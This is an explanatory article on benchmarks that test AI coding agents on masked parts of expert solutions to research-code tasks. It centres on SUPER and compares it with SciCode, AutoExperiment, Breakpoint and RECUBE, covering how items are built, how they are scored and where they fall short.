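# Masked sub-problem benchmarks: deriving many test items from a few full tasks

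## Full tasks, masked sub-problems and the problem they address

A masked sub-problem benchmark tests AI agents on parts of long tasks. Its makers take a task that an expert has already completed, delete one part of the expert's work, leave in place whatever the agent will need, and ask the agent to supply the missing part. Deleting a different part gives another test item, so one laborious task can supply several smaller items. *SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives 152 such items from 45 tasks involving machine-learning research code.

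### One job from start to finish

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It receives a request and writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the output, and the model keeps writing commands this way until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. A code repository is the folder that holds a software project, usually with a README file that explains how to run it. Research repositories can be hard for other people to use. The median one in SUPER had 14 stars on GitHub, a rough count of the people who have bookmarked it, compared with 12,557 for the repositories in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of software fixes. Obscure code tends to have little documentation, and it often needs old library versions that nobody recorded.

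Here is one of the 45 jobs, slightly shortened. Fine-tune a small language model, roberta-base, on MRPC (pairs of sentences, labelled as paraphrases or not) with the code for a training method called GaLore. Load only the first ten examples of each part of the dataset, go through them once, use the listed settings, and report accuracy and F1. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of pairs the model labelled as paraphrases that really are, with recall R, the share of real paraphrases it found:

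F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Bogin and colleagues deliberately used only ten examples, far too few to train anything useful, because they wanted jobs that need no graphics card and at most ten minutes of computing. This is enough for a test, where the final numbers only have to be reproducible.

To get those numbers, someone has to copy the repository, install compatible versions of its libraries, find where the code loads its data, limit that data to ten rows, perhaps change code that expects a graphics card, run the training script and read off the result. A hired expert did this in a notebook, a document of code cells that run in sequence. The notebook is the *gold solution*, meaning an expert's solution that the benchmark's makers have checked and re-run. The accuracy and F1 it produces are the *gold output*, and an agent's score is the share of its values that match the gold output to within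 0.01. An agent given only the request, and no part of the solution, faces the *full task*.

### Why full tasks measure badly on their own

Users care about full tasks, but the first obstacle to building a benchmark entirely from them is cost. Bogin and colleagues paid experts $30 to $40 an hour, normally for up to four hours a task, and spent $6,580 on 50 solutions, of which they kept 45. That is about $146 for each task kept, excluding the time spent writing the tasks and reviewing the solutions. The tasks were also short, with gold solutions averaging 44 lines of code. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes good reference solutions as increasingly expensive and slow to collect and validate as tasks get longer and more realistic.

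Running the tests costs money too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on long command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which has 46 tasks. A run took 89 minutes on average, and the average cost per task ranged from about $3.60 to $26, depending on the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *FeatureArc* tests agents on building software features in stages, cite cost as the reason for evaluating on a selected subset of 73 tasks. With so few tasks, a single lucky run can noticeably change the overall score, since one extra success on 45 tasks adds 2.2 percentage points.

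A failure on a full task also reveals very little. Bogin and colleagues point out that an agent that loads the data but never trains gets the same accuracy as one that fails at the start. Such zeros are common because the chances of completing each step multiply. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps will complete all ten about 3% of the time, if the steps are independent. Li and colleagues graded the intermediate goals of every run as well as the final result. Of 782 runs, 6.4% passed and 30.8% made almost no progress. The remaining 62.8% made some progress, but pass/fail grading would have scored them all as failures. Under the strictest threshold, ten of the 17 models tied at zero.

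A long item scored all-or-nothing is also more vulnerable to mistakes made by the people who wrote it. In *SciCode*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) had scientists split 80 research problems into 338 coding steps, and counted a problem as solved only if every step passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models they tested, solved 26.0% of the steps and 4.6% of the problems. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked each test problem and found 192 defects that made the grader reject correct answers, such as wrong reference values and tolerances that were too tight. The defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems, since one faulty step can make a whole problem fail. Repairing the defects raised the scores of twelve current models from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems, and from 45–60% to 84–98% on steps. Shorter items therefore don't correct a faulty gold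 output, but they keep one fault from failing a whole problem.

### What a masked sub-problem consists of

A masked sub-problem has four parts. The GaLore job could yield one like this:

- The *mask* is the part of the gold solution that the makers remove and the agent must supply. Here it is the edit that limits the dataset to ten examples.
- The *prefix* is the set of unmasked steps that run before the agent starts: copying the repository, installing the right library versions.
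- The *goal* is a text stating what remains to do. For example: the installation is finished; make the training script load only the first ten examples of each part, run it, and report accuracy and F1.
- The *gold output* is the result to match, in this case the same two numbers as in the full task.

A *source task* is the full task from which a group of sub-problems comes. Masking the choice of library versions in the same job could produce a second item, and masking the command that starts the training could produce a third. The *sub-problem score* is the average success over such items, and the *full-task score* is the average success over full tasks run from the beginning.

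A masked sub-problem gives the agent two kinds of help. The agent starts from a *prepared state*, which is built from the gold solution and therefore correct, and the goal text narrows the search. The full request also asks for ten examples, but as one instruction among several, with the installation still to do. The goal text helps more when the mask covers a repair that the full request doesn't mention. For instance, if the masked code is what lets a script run without a graphics card, SUPER's goal text tells the agent to make the code run on an ordinary processor. In the full task, an agent may have to work that out from an error message, and the diagnosis can be a good part of the work.

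### From missing words to missing code

In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed measuring how readable a text is by deleting some of its words and counting how many of them readers can restore. McKamey (2006), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, quotes his example, "Chickens cackle and _________ quack." Taylor named the method the cloze procedure after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the way people complete a familiar pattern that is missing a piece. By 1956 he was using it to test readers' comprehension.

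Masked language modelling uses the same exercise to train a neural network. Engineers hide some words in a text, have the network predict them, correct the network, and repeat this over a very large amount of text. Devlin and colleagues did this in 2019 with BERT, and roberta-base, the model in the GaLore job, was trained the same way.

Bogin and colleagues call their approach "loosely inspired" by both, which is a fair description. Taylor deleted words mechanically. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on Taylor's *“Cloze Procedure”* (2022), quotes Taylor contrasting his method with the ordinary sentence-completion test, whose author picks each missing word to probe a particular piece of knowledge. SUPER's masks are closer to sentence completion, because its makers chose each one by hand to isolate one kind of difficulty. Cloze answers are graded against the deleted word, while SUPER accepts any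 code that leads to the right output.

Language testers have argued for decades about what a correctly filled gap proves, and the same question applies to masked code. Critics such as Alderson and Bachman objected that deleting every nth word removes mostly small grammatical words, which a reader can restore from a single sentence without following the text. To test this, researchers shuffled the sentences of a passage. Chihara and colleagues found in 1977 that readers did worse on the shuffled version, but Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin found no significant difference in 1982. McKamey's review includes more useful evidence from two small studies in which people thought aloud as they filled the gaps. Sasaki's eight participants, with every sixth word missing, mostly needed information from the same clause. Yamashita's twelve participants filled gaps chosen because the missing words depended on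 other sentences, and they most often drew on the wider text. What a gap measures therefore seems to depend a good deal on which words the tester removes. In code, an agent may be able to restore a masked version number from the last error message alone, but it may have to read much of the repository to restore a masked data loader.

### What SUPER's makers wanted from them

Bogin and colleagues give several reasons for masking. Whole tasks provide a "sparse signal of success", which gives developers little guidance for improving an agent in small steps. Sub-problems also let them break results down by type of difficulty. They also argue that sub-problems are realistic, because people who use a coding assistant have often written and run some code already and ask for help with whatever is still broken.

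A masked sub-problem only partly resembles a user's request for help midway through a task. The user can usually say what is wrong, much as the goal text does, but their earlier work may contain mistakes. The fault may be three cells above the place where the error appeared, or the user may have misunderstood the problem. In a masked sub-problem, everything before the agent's first command is known to be right. The format therefore fits a competent user with one well-understood obstacle better than a user who is lost.

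### Three measurements that look alike

Suppose an agent attempts the full GaLore task. It installs everything correctly, forgets to limit the data to ten examples, launches the training properly, and reports the wrong F1 because of the extra data. There are at least three ways to score the agent on the training step, and they give different results.

One approach is to give partial credit within a single full run. With four equally weighted checks (libraries installed, data limited, training completed, F1 correct), the run earns 2 out of 4. Li and colleagues grade this way, using a weighted average over intermediate goals. SUPER's *landmarks* serve a similar purpose. They are outputs showing that a step ran, though not that it ran correctly. Partial credit shows how far a run got, but it gives little information about steps the agent never reached, and an earlier mistake can make a later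 step lose its points.

In a masked sub-problem, the agent would instead start from a prepared state, with the data already limited to ten examples, and would have to train and report. This agent would pass with a score of 1, and its carelessness with the data would not show up unless another item masked the data step.

The third measurement grades the later stage from the agent's *own state*, including any errors from its earlier work. On the untrimmed data, the F1 is wrong and the stage scores 0, even though the agent made no mistake in that stage. Wang and colleagues use this approach with agents that repeatedly extend a software feature on top of their own code, and nobody repairs or reports a failed stage. The agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Inherited errors explain part of that difference,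 but another part could be that a hard feature is hard at every stage.

A cleaner comparison keeps the work fixed and changes only the starting point. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave agents series of related bugs in the same project. In one condition, the agent started each bug from a prepared state, with expert fixes for all earlier bugs already in place. In another, it worked on top of its own earlier fixes. Averaged over seven models and three agent set-ups, success per bug was 58.9% from the prepared state and 36.5% from the agent's own. The first figure is probably a little high, because the study kept only series in which a trial model had solved more than half the bugs from prepared states. But both conditions used the same bugs, and that selection alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point drop. The experiments in *SWE-Residual* (2026) have a related design, in which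 the agent starts from a state left by an earlier agent and the request, tests and budget stay the same.

Tian and colleagues built SciCode so that a model can attempt each step using either the gold code for the earlier steps or its own. They recommend gold code for isolating the current step and the model's own code for realism, since errors then accumulate. If a table reports only "sub-problem accuracy", readers can't tell which setup was used.

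The best agent in SUPER's original tests scored 46.1% on the masked sub-problems and 16.3% on the full tasks. In 2025, Bragg and colleagues reported a new full-task record of 41% on the same 45 tasks. Masking gave Bogin and colleagues more items and fewer scores of zero. It is less clear how much more they learned, because the 152 items from 45 source tasks share repositories, experts and quirks, and so provide less evidence than 152 unrelated items would. A sub-problem score of 46.1% also does not translate directly into a number of completed full tasks, because an agent could get better at every step from a prepared state and still fail the whole task through an error of its own that it never noticed. The value of the method depends on how much of the apparent gain in evidence is real and how well a sub-problem score can predict the full-task score.

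## Cutting sub-problems out of an expert's solution

Bogin and colleagues cut their 152 sub-problems by hand. They could do this only because each source task already had a notebook that ran from the first cell to the last and gave the same answer every time. They therefore made many of the choices that shaped the sub-problems earlier, when they picked the tasks and told the experts how to solve them.

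### Choosing the source tasks

The benchmark is based on two common situations, in which a researcher wants to reproduce a number from a paper or run the paper's experiment with a different dataset, model or configuration. Its repositories were sampled from Papers With Code, a database that links papers to their code, and limited to text-based projects from 2021 or later. Each of the final 45 repositories has one task, built around an experiment that the README described or that a script in the repository could run. Where possible, the task uses a dataset or model that the documentation doesn't cover, to make the job harder. The extra work can range from changing one line in a configuration file, if the code already supports the dataset, to writing a new data loader.

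The repositories have a median of 14 GitHub stars, with a range from 0 to 2,826. GaLore's has 1,332 and is one of only five above a thousand, so the job described earlier uses better-known code than most. The makers wanted obscure code because people struggle to set it up. They cite a 2023 study by Storks and colleagues in which both beginners and advanced researchers found setting up the code base the hardest part of reproducing an experiment. A popular, well-maintained project would remove much of that difficulty.

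The limit of ten minutes' computing without a graphics card keeps the computing cost to two or three cents per problem, excluding the model provider's charges. Bogin and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't make the tasks easier, because the agent has to find where the code loads its data and make programs written for a graphics card run without one. That seems right, but it means that some of the difficulty comes from the testing budget. Eleven of the 152 sub-problems test whether the agent can remove graphics-card calls from somebody else's code, which a researcher with a graphics card never needs to do.

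### Getting a solution that gives the same answer twice

The makers hired experts through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Applicants first had to complete a pilot task that the makers had already solved, so their work could be compared with a known solution and result. The experts then worked in Google Colab, an online notebook service, so every solution arrived in the same form.

Bogin and colleagues also told the experts to change the repository's files as little as possible and to put new code in notebook cells. For example, if a dataset came in the wrong format, the expert was to convert it in a cell rather than change the repository's loader. When an edit to the repository was unavoidable, the expert made it with a command in the notebook, such as one that applies a saved patch. These rules make a solution much easier to cut up, because each change is in a cell that someone can remove.

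Each expert handed in the notebook, the answer, the repository's commit (an identifier for one exact version of the code) and a list of every installed library with its version number. Research code and the libraries it uses change, so a notebook without these records might stop working within months. Even with them, the benchmark isn't fully stable, because every run fetches code, packages and data from outside websites that the makers acknowledge they can't control.

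Experts also had to use default settings where they existed and report every decision the task left open. For example, if the code had no default batch size and an expert chose 8, the expert reported that choice and the benchmark's makers added it to the task's text. Otherwise, two agents could both do the task correctly and get different results. The GaLore request lists nine settings, including the random seed. Real requests are rarely so complete, so SUPER tests very little of an agent's judgement about what to do when the instructions leave a choice open, and the same is true of its sub-problems.

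Finally, the makers checked that every notebook followed the task, ran in their own environment, recorded every decision, and gave the same result on repeated runs to within 0.01. They sent some back for correction and repaired others themselves. They rejected any solution that needed a different version of Python, and they had told the experts to skip a task if installation took more than an hour, unless given permission to continue. These rules are sensible when experts are paid by the hour, but they exclude the repositories with the worst installation problems, so the installation items in SUPER are probably easier than what a researcher would meet in a random sample of obscure code.

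The 45 surviving solutions average 14.4 cells and 44.3 lines of code, not counting comments. An agent usually has to do more, because it has to open each file with a command and its failed attempts stay in its record. The experts could read the repository in a browser or an editor, and they didn't have to keep cells with failed attempts.

### From notebook to sub-problem

The cutting itself goes as follows:

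1. Group the cells by the difficulty they deal with. The cells that download and modify the dataset form a data block, for instance, even if other cells stand between them.
2. Pick one block and mask it, so that the item tests one kind of difficulty.
3. Find the cells that don't depend on the masked block. These can run without it, and they become the prefix.
4. Choose a goal cell, a step that remains to be done and that visibly succeeds or fails. A training script makes a good goal because it prints its results when it finishes.
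5. Write the request. It tells the agent that some steps are already complete, what is missing, and what to get running.
6. Run the prefix in the environment where the agent will work, then let the agent start.

The third step is delicate because the order of cells in a notebook is partly accidental. An expert might download the evaluation data in the third-to-last cell, although they could have done it first. Stopping the notebook just before the mask would be simpler, but it would leave the agent to do steps like this that are unrelated to the difficulty being tested. Sorting cells by their dependencies lets the benchmark's makers move some of these later steps into the prefix. Somebody has to work out the dependencies, and in SUPER a person did this by reading the notebook.

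Bogin and colleagues give the agent the prefix as history. They place each command and its output at the start of the agent's record, with a note that the user ran it beforehand. To save space, the record keeps only the last 500 characters of output from older steps. It shows which commands were run and roughly how they ended, but not what the expert learned along the way, since reading a README in a browser leaves no trace in a notebook. An agent that needs to understand the data loader still has to read the file.

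### One item worked through

PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library. In PyTorch code, `.cuda()` is the call that moves a model or some data onto a graphics card, and on a machine without a suitable card it stops the program with an error. Research code often contains such calls in several files. Suppose that an expert has solved a training task in seven cells:

| Cell | What it does | Cells it needs | Role in the sub-problem |
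|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the repository | none | prefix |
| 2 | Installs the listed libraries | 1 | prefix |
| 3 | Downloads the dataset | none | prefix |
| 4 | Edits the loader to keep ten rows | 1 | prefix |
| 5 | Removes the `.cuda()` calls | 1 | mask |
| 6 | Runs `train.py` | 1 to 5 | goal |
| 7 | Reads the results file and reports accuracy | 6 | left to the agent |

The makers mask cell 5. Cell 6 can't go into the prefix because training crashes without the edit, and cell 7 can't because there is no results file until training has finished. Cells 1 to 4 run normally. The agent is now asked to make the code run on a CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, and to get `train.py` to finish. A typical agent would run the script, read the error, search the files for `.cuda()`, remove the calls and rerun it. It could also solve the problem differently, since SUPER grades the reported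 result and not the code. The experts' solutions to items of this kind are about five lines long.

If the makers overlook a dependency and leave cell 6 in the prefix, it crashes, and the agent's record opens with an unintended error message. Cell 7 then fails too. This is a nuisance, but the makers will see it the first time they run the item.

A failure that raises no error is worse. Suppose they instead mask cell 4, the edit that limits the data to ten rows, and the notebook has one more cell, which converts the dataset into numbers and saves the result to disk. That cell runs without the edit, so it looks independent and stays in the prefix, but it saves the whole dataset instead of ten rows. The agent then edits the loader correctly and starts the training script, which finds the saved file and uses it. The accuracy comes out wrong, and the agent gets a zero for a fault that was already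 in the prepared state.

Patches cause a similar problem. A patch normally records a few unchanged lines around each edit, and applying it fails if those lines don't match the file. Two edits to neighbouring lines can therefore depend on each other even when they change unrelated settings, such as the batch size and the data path.

All of these mistakes show up if the makers replay the expert's own work in the new order, with the prefix first, then the masked cells and the goal, and compare the result with the gold output. Bogin and colleagues confirmed that the gold solutions got perfect scores on every measure three times in a row. A replay can't detect the opposite mistake, in which the prefix already supplies what the mask took away. If the masked cell installs an older version of a library, and a kept cell installs another package that requires the same version, the expert's solution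 still works but the agent has nothing left to fix. To catch this, the makers would have to run the goal without the masked cells and check that it fails.

### The yield

The 45 notebooks gave 152 sub-problems, about 3.4 each. The experts' fees come to roughly $43 per sub-problem, compared with $146 per full task, though this leaves out the time the makers spent cutting out the sub-problems. The table lists the categories, with item counts calculated from the percentages that Bogin and colleagues report and line counts averaged over the expert code for each kind of item.

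| Category | Items | Share | Lines | What the missing code does, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 38 | 25.0% | 6.5 | Runs the evaluation script, then loads its output file to report the results |
| Data | 36 | 23.7% | 22.7 | Downloads a custom dataset, adapts the loader, keeps ten rows |
| Dependencies | 30 | 19.7% | 4.1 | Installs an older version of a library so that old code runs |
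| Configuration | 19 | 12.5% | 8.2 | Edits scripts to set the details of the experiment |
| Issue | 14 | 9.2% | 5.8 | Repairs a bug, such as arrays of incompatible shapes |
| CPU | 11 | 7.2% | 5.1 | Removes `.cuda()` calls |
| Other | 4 | 2.6% | 3.8 | Saves the trained model so that the evaluation can load it |

In the largest category, the masked part is the goal step. Everything before it is already done, and the agent has to run the last part and report the answer.

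The average item is 9.8 lines long, less than a quarter of a full solution, but the data items are much longer. They make up 24% of the sub-problems and 55% of the code. Since every item counts equally in the sub-problem score, an agent gains as much from changing one version number as from writing a loader for an unfamiliar dataset. The mix of items also depends on what happened to be in these 45 notebooks and how the makers chose to group the cells, so dependencies account for a fifth of the score without anyone having planned it. Splitting the long data blocks in two would have put much more weight on data, using the same expert work.

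### What agents scored in 2024

Bogin and colleagues tested three agent designs. ReAct is a basic loop in which the model writes a thought before each command. ReAct-SUPER adds a command for replacing lines in a file. SWE-Agent, built to resolve reported software bugs, has tools for reading, scrolling through and editing files. They scored nine combinations of design and language model on both sets. GPT-4o's scores on the full tasks are averages of three runs.

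| Design | Model | Sub-problem score | Full-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4o | 46.1% | 16.3% |
| ReAct-SUPER | GPT-4o | 41.6% | 14.4% |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 12.2% |
| ReAct-SUPER | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% | 5.6% |
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4o mini | 27.0% | 3.3% |
| ReAct-SUPER | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 6.1% |
| SWE-Agent | Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4% | 5.6% |
| SWE-Agent | Mixtral 8x22B | 9.5% | 1.1% |
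| ReAct-SUPER | Mixtral 8x22B | 7.0% | 3.3% |

On the full tasks, the six combinations without GPT-4o all score between 1.1% and 6.1%, a spread of five points, or little more than two tasks out of 45. A developer working with one of these weaker models could hardly tell from the full tasks whether a change had helped. The sub-problems were meant to make such differences easier to see, and on them the same six combinations range from 7.0% to 31.5%.

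SUPER uses its sub-problems this way to test changes to the agent. Adding the editing command to ReAct raised the score from 37.0% to 41.6%. Without it, agents tended to edit files with `sed`, which suits simple changes to single lines. Letting ReAct-SUPER retry after a failure raised the score further, to 45.4%. It had up to three attempts within one shared token budget and wrote a reflection on the failure before each new attempt. SUPER calls this second gain minimal. Both gains are only about four points on 152 related items, so neither is strong evidence by itself.

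The two columns of the table don't come from equal conditions, quite apart from the prepared state. Every run had at most 30 minutes for executing commands, but the limits on text differed. Bogin and colleagues allowed 400,000 input tokens for a sub-problem and 600,000 for a full task, where a token is a word or a piece of one. That looks generous to the full tasks until one considers how the agent uses up its tokens. It sends its whole history to the model again at every step, and the limit applies to the sum over all steps. If each step adds t tokens to the history, then n steps cost about

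t × n(n + 1) / 2

The cost grows with the square of the number of steps, so a budget 1.5 times as large would allow only about √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as many steps. In practice, part of each call, such as the fixed instructions, doesn't grow with the history, so the true increase is between 22% and 50%. With that larger budget, the agent has to produce the equivalent of 44 lines of expert code for a full task, while the average sub-problem needs about ten. The prefix takes up some room in a sub-problem's history, which narrows the difference a little. Even so, an agent was more likely to run out of budget on a full task, and a run that hits the limit before submitting an answer scores zero. Some of the gap between 46.1% and 16.3% may therefore come from the budgets rather than from how well the agent handles long work.

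These scores are for 2024 models, and only the full-task column has been updated since. Bragg and colleagues included the 45 full tasks in AstaBench but left the masked sub-problems out of the test. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), where much of the team behind both benchmarks works, describes the full tasks as SUPER's hardest set, which an agent must complete from scratch without hints. In AstaBench's plain ReAct set-up, GPT-5-mini scored 34.6% and GPT-4o 5.9%. GPT-4o's score is about half of what it had scored with ReAct in 2024, but with a margin of error of 6.7 points the two results are compatible. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that newer models have since raised the top scores substantially in the category that combines these tasks with two other coding benchmarks. There is no sub-problem score to compare with the full-task record of 41%, so the gap between the two columns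 is known only for models that are now outdated.

### Tasks with no solution to cut

SUPER has a third set that shows the value of the experts' notebooks. GPT-4o wrote all of its 604 tasks (602 according to the abstract of the published paper), each from a different repository. Bogin and colleagues started with 5,915 repositories and used a program to discard those that it couldn't copy, that had no README, or that relied on a paid language model. GPT-4o then judged from the documentation whether each remaining project could use a common dataset and a small model, run without a graphics card, and start from an example command. This left 1,006 repositories. For each one, GPT-4o read the README and wrote a task that named a goal, a dataset, a model and a script to run. Bogin and colleagues dropped tasks that were missing a detail or named a script that didn't exist.

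This costs very little per task, but nobody has solved the tasks. The makers checked a sample of 100 and found 81 feasible. Most of the others had dead links or missing code, or made no sense, such as a task that asks for a classifier to generate text. If the sample is representative, even a perfect agent would fail on nearly a fifth of the set, and nobody can tell which tasks those are without attempting them.

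The automatic tasks have no gold output either, so the grading is cruder. A run passes if the named script executes for at least ten seconds without an error. The makers tested this check on ReAct-SUPER's runs on the masked sub-problems, where they knew the right answers. It agreed with the landmarks in 90% of cases and with the accuracy of the answer in 69%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because ReAct-SUPER's best score on those items without retries was 41.6%, so a check that failed every run would have agreed with accuracy in roughly 58% of cases. On 250 of the automatic tasks, pass rates ranged from 5.2% to 18.8%, and the makers found the ranking of agents mostly consistent with the one on the sub-problems. In at least one odd result, plain ReAct did better with GPT-4o mini (16.0%) than with the larger GPT-4o (14.0%).

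An automatic task mostly involves installing the libraries and getting an experiment to start, while an expert task may involve a dataset that the code has never handled. Automatic tasks also have no solution to mask, so a developer can't break them into smaller items. An agent's own successful run might substitute for one, but somebody would first have to check that it was right, which is the work the experts were paid to do.

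The makers intended the automatic set for development and training, so that developers wouldn't tune their agents on the test tasks. That separation has not held completely. Ai2 reported in April 2026 that the company General Reasoning had turned the 45 expert tasks into a reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for success. Since all 152 sub-problems come from those tasks, a model trained there would have practised them too, and its scores on the expert tasks or the sub-problems would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar code.

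## Choosing where to cut and how much to remove

SUPER cuts along notebook cells, so most of its masks are a few lines long and cover one practical difficulty. Other benchmarks remove anything from a single function to a paper's entire contribution. The size of the mask affects how hard an item is, how many items each source task yields and, less obviously, how much of the design the agent has to work out for itself.

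### From one missing function to five

A function, a named block of code that other parts of a program can call, is a convenient unit to remove. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built the AutoExperiment benchmark by removing functions from the code behind four machine-learning papers. They chose 85 functions, 14 to 33 from each paper. The agent receives the paper, the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment and the name of the missing function. It must write the missing code, run the experiment and reproduce the results.

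AutoExperiment removes one to five functions at a time. If no functions were missing, an agent would only have to run someone else's experiment, while if all were missing, it would have to rebuild the experiment from the paper's text. The benchmark covers the easier part of that range. Testing every combination of functions from the four code bases would cost too much, so Kim and colleagues sampled at most 100 for each number of missing functions.

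Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded on 36.5% of the items with one function missing, 9.6% with two, and close to 0% with five. Most of this drop is what one would expect from requiring more functions to be correct. If the model restored each function independently with a 36.5% chance, it would restore two in 0.365² ≈ 13.3% of cases and five in about 0.6%. The measured 9.6% is lower than 13.3%, perhaps because two gaps in the same code make each other harder to fill. But with at most 100 items per setting, each rate has a standard error of at least three to five points, so the difference could easily be chance.

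By the same arithmetic, larger masks should become more useful as models improve. A model that restores a single function 90% of the time would restore five in 59% of cases, on the same assumption. The one-function items would be too easy for that model, but the five-function items, from which Kim and colleagues learned almost nothing about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would distinguish it well from competing models.

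A single attempt can also make an item look harder than it is. Kim and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found a significant gap between how often models succeeded on one attempt and how often they succeeded at least once in five attempts. They also found that agents able to run and debug their code could do better than models following a fixed sequence of steps. Some failures at a given mask size therefore come from unreliability or the agent's set-up.

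### Long functions, central functions and hidden ones

Two functions in the same program can differ greatly in difficulty. Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Breakpoint*, using 930 tasks generated automatically from 30 popular Python projects. In one version, they deleted the body of a function, kept its documentation and signature (its name and inputs), and told the agent which function it was. The agent succeeded if it got the project's tests to pass again.

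They described each function by its number of lines and by its harmonic centrality, which measures how closely the rest of the program depends on it:

H(f) = Σ 1 / d(g, f)

The sum covers every other function g that can reach f through a chain of calls, and d(g, f) is the number of calls in the shortest such chain. For example, a function with three direct callers, each with two callers of its own, scores 3 × 1 + 6 × ½ = 6.

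Length affected difficulty more than centrality did. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, while the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20%. For a function that an agent would otherwise restore half the time, these increases would lower the success rate to 31% and 44%, respectively. When Hariharan and colleagues added centrality to a statistical model that already included length, the fit hardly improved. McFadden's R², which would be 1 for perfect prediction, rose from 0.216 to 0.221. Choosing longer functions is therefore a simple way to make items harder, although much of what makes a function hard to restore remains unexplained.

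Neither measure clearly predicted difficulty when the agent had to find the fault itself. In this version, a language model plants a subtle error in a function, and the agent is given only the failing tests and told that an error exists. Once a model identified the faulty function, it solved the task 59% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, so finding the function was a large part of the difficulty. When Hariharan and colleagues damaged four related functions at once, o4-mini repaired none of the programs, even with twice the usual budget.

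A planted error differs from a mask because code that looks complete can mislead the agent. Even with masks of equal length, two benchmarks can measure quite different abilities if only one includes the location of the missing code in its goal text.

### What the rest of the program gives away

Masking a whole file adds some of the work of fitting code together. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) masks 366 Python files from 20 popular repositories, one file at a time. It uses repositories created after January 2025 to make it less likely that the models had seen the code in training. In each target file, it deletes the import statements, which list the other modules the file uses, and replaces every function body with a line that raises an error. Signatures and any documentation stay in place, as do all the other files. More than half of the target files have no documentation, so the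 model often has to infer from other code what a function should do.

GPT-5 received all the remaining code in one prompt and had to return the completed file. It passed every test for 37.6% of the files and, on average, 60.4% of a file's tests. Hong and colleagues separate internal tests, which check the file's own logic, from external tests, which use the file the way other parts of the program do. GPT-5 passed every internal test for 45.7% of files and every external test for 35.4%.

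They conclude that integration is harder than self-contained logic. Part of the gap could arise because there are more external tests, and each is another chance to fail. The average share of tests passed largely avoids this problem, and by that measure the gap is smaller, 63.7% for self-contained logic against 57.2% for integration. Integration scores lower for all eight models they tested, so the conclusion seems sound. It also depends on tests that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote, because the repositories' developers hadn't supplied tests for this purpose. The makers of such a benchmark can use the developers' code as the solution, but somebody still has to build the grading.

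The other files can help a lot, because they contain examples of the missing code in use. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini tools that identify which files call the masked one, which files resemble it and how its classes relate to others. The model passed every test on 38.8% of files with these tools, compared with 31.2% when it used ordinary shell commands. The callers probably explain only part of the gain, since the tools also supplied other information.

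*SpecAgent* (2025), a study of code completion, treats it as a flaw when a benchmark removes a function but leaves the code that calls it. A developer who hasn't written a function yet usually hasn't written its callers either, so leaving them in gives the model information it usually wouldn't have in real use. The proposed remedy is an agent that removes the callers and everything else connected with the missing function from the repository, while keeping the rest of the program working.

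Benchmark makers often keep at least the interfaces. For instance, *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a method for generating software tasks automatically, masks the bodies of functions but leaves their declarations and signatures. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Code that calls the masked function belongs in a test of repair, because somebody fixing a broken program would see those calls, but it makes a test of writing new code too easy. Kim and colleagues examined a related leak by running AutoExperiment without the text of the paper, which helps show how much of the answer can be inferred from the remaining code.

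### Steps written by the author of the problem

The scientists who wrote SciCode's problems divided them into steps. The median problem has three steps and the longest has 15, and each step asks for one function with specified inputs and outputs. Many of the problems come from scripts that scientists use in their own research, so the writers could put the boundaries where a colleague would expect them, which is an advantage over cutting by line or by file. This method also takes a lot of skilled labour. Tian and colleagues had at least two scientists in the same field and one from another field check each problem, and the checkers still missed many faults.

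The benchmark has three switches, so there are eight ways to run it:

- The prompt can include a scientific background text for each step, or leave it out.
- The code for the earlier steps can be the gold solution or the model's own work.
- The score can count single steps or whole problems.

Tian and colleagues' standard setting for SciCode gives the model no background and has it build on its own earlier code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original results, 26.0% of steps and 4.6% of problems, both come from this setting and differ only in what they count. The 26.0% is not directly comparable to SUPER's 46.1%, because in SciCode the model built on its own earlier code.

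With the background text included, the same model solved 35.4% of steps and 12.3% of problems, raising its total from three to eight of the 65 test problems. The background text explains the science and contains no solution code, so some of the failures in the standard setting probably came from gaps in scientific knowledge. Benchmark makers can therefore change the difficulty considerably without moving the boundaries of the mask.

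Gold code for earlier steps also helps. Tian and colleagues found that success on a step generally rose with the number of gold steps before it, apart from a dip at seven, and declined after nine. They suggest that the earlier solutions act as worked examples until the growing text becomes hard to manage. The results for the latest steps are uncertain, because few problems are that long and late steps may differ from early ones in content. The pattern is still a reason to record how much correct code precedes each item, since two masks of the same size can differ in difficulty when one leaves the agent two solved steps as examples and the other leaves none.

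None of these switches requires the model to plan the solution. Even when Tian and colleagues score whole problems, the prompts present the steps one by one, along with their interfaces. A model that solves a SciCode problem has carried out a scientist's plan. That is a useful ability, but a researcher starting a project also has to write the plan.

### Removing everything that a paper contributed

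A much larger mask can give some of the planning back to the agent. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the code released with a paper, deletes the part that implements the paper's contribution, and asks the agent to write a better replacement. It has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. All but one start from published code, and the other is an original codebreaking challenge.

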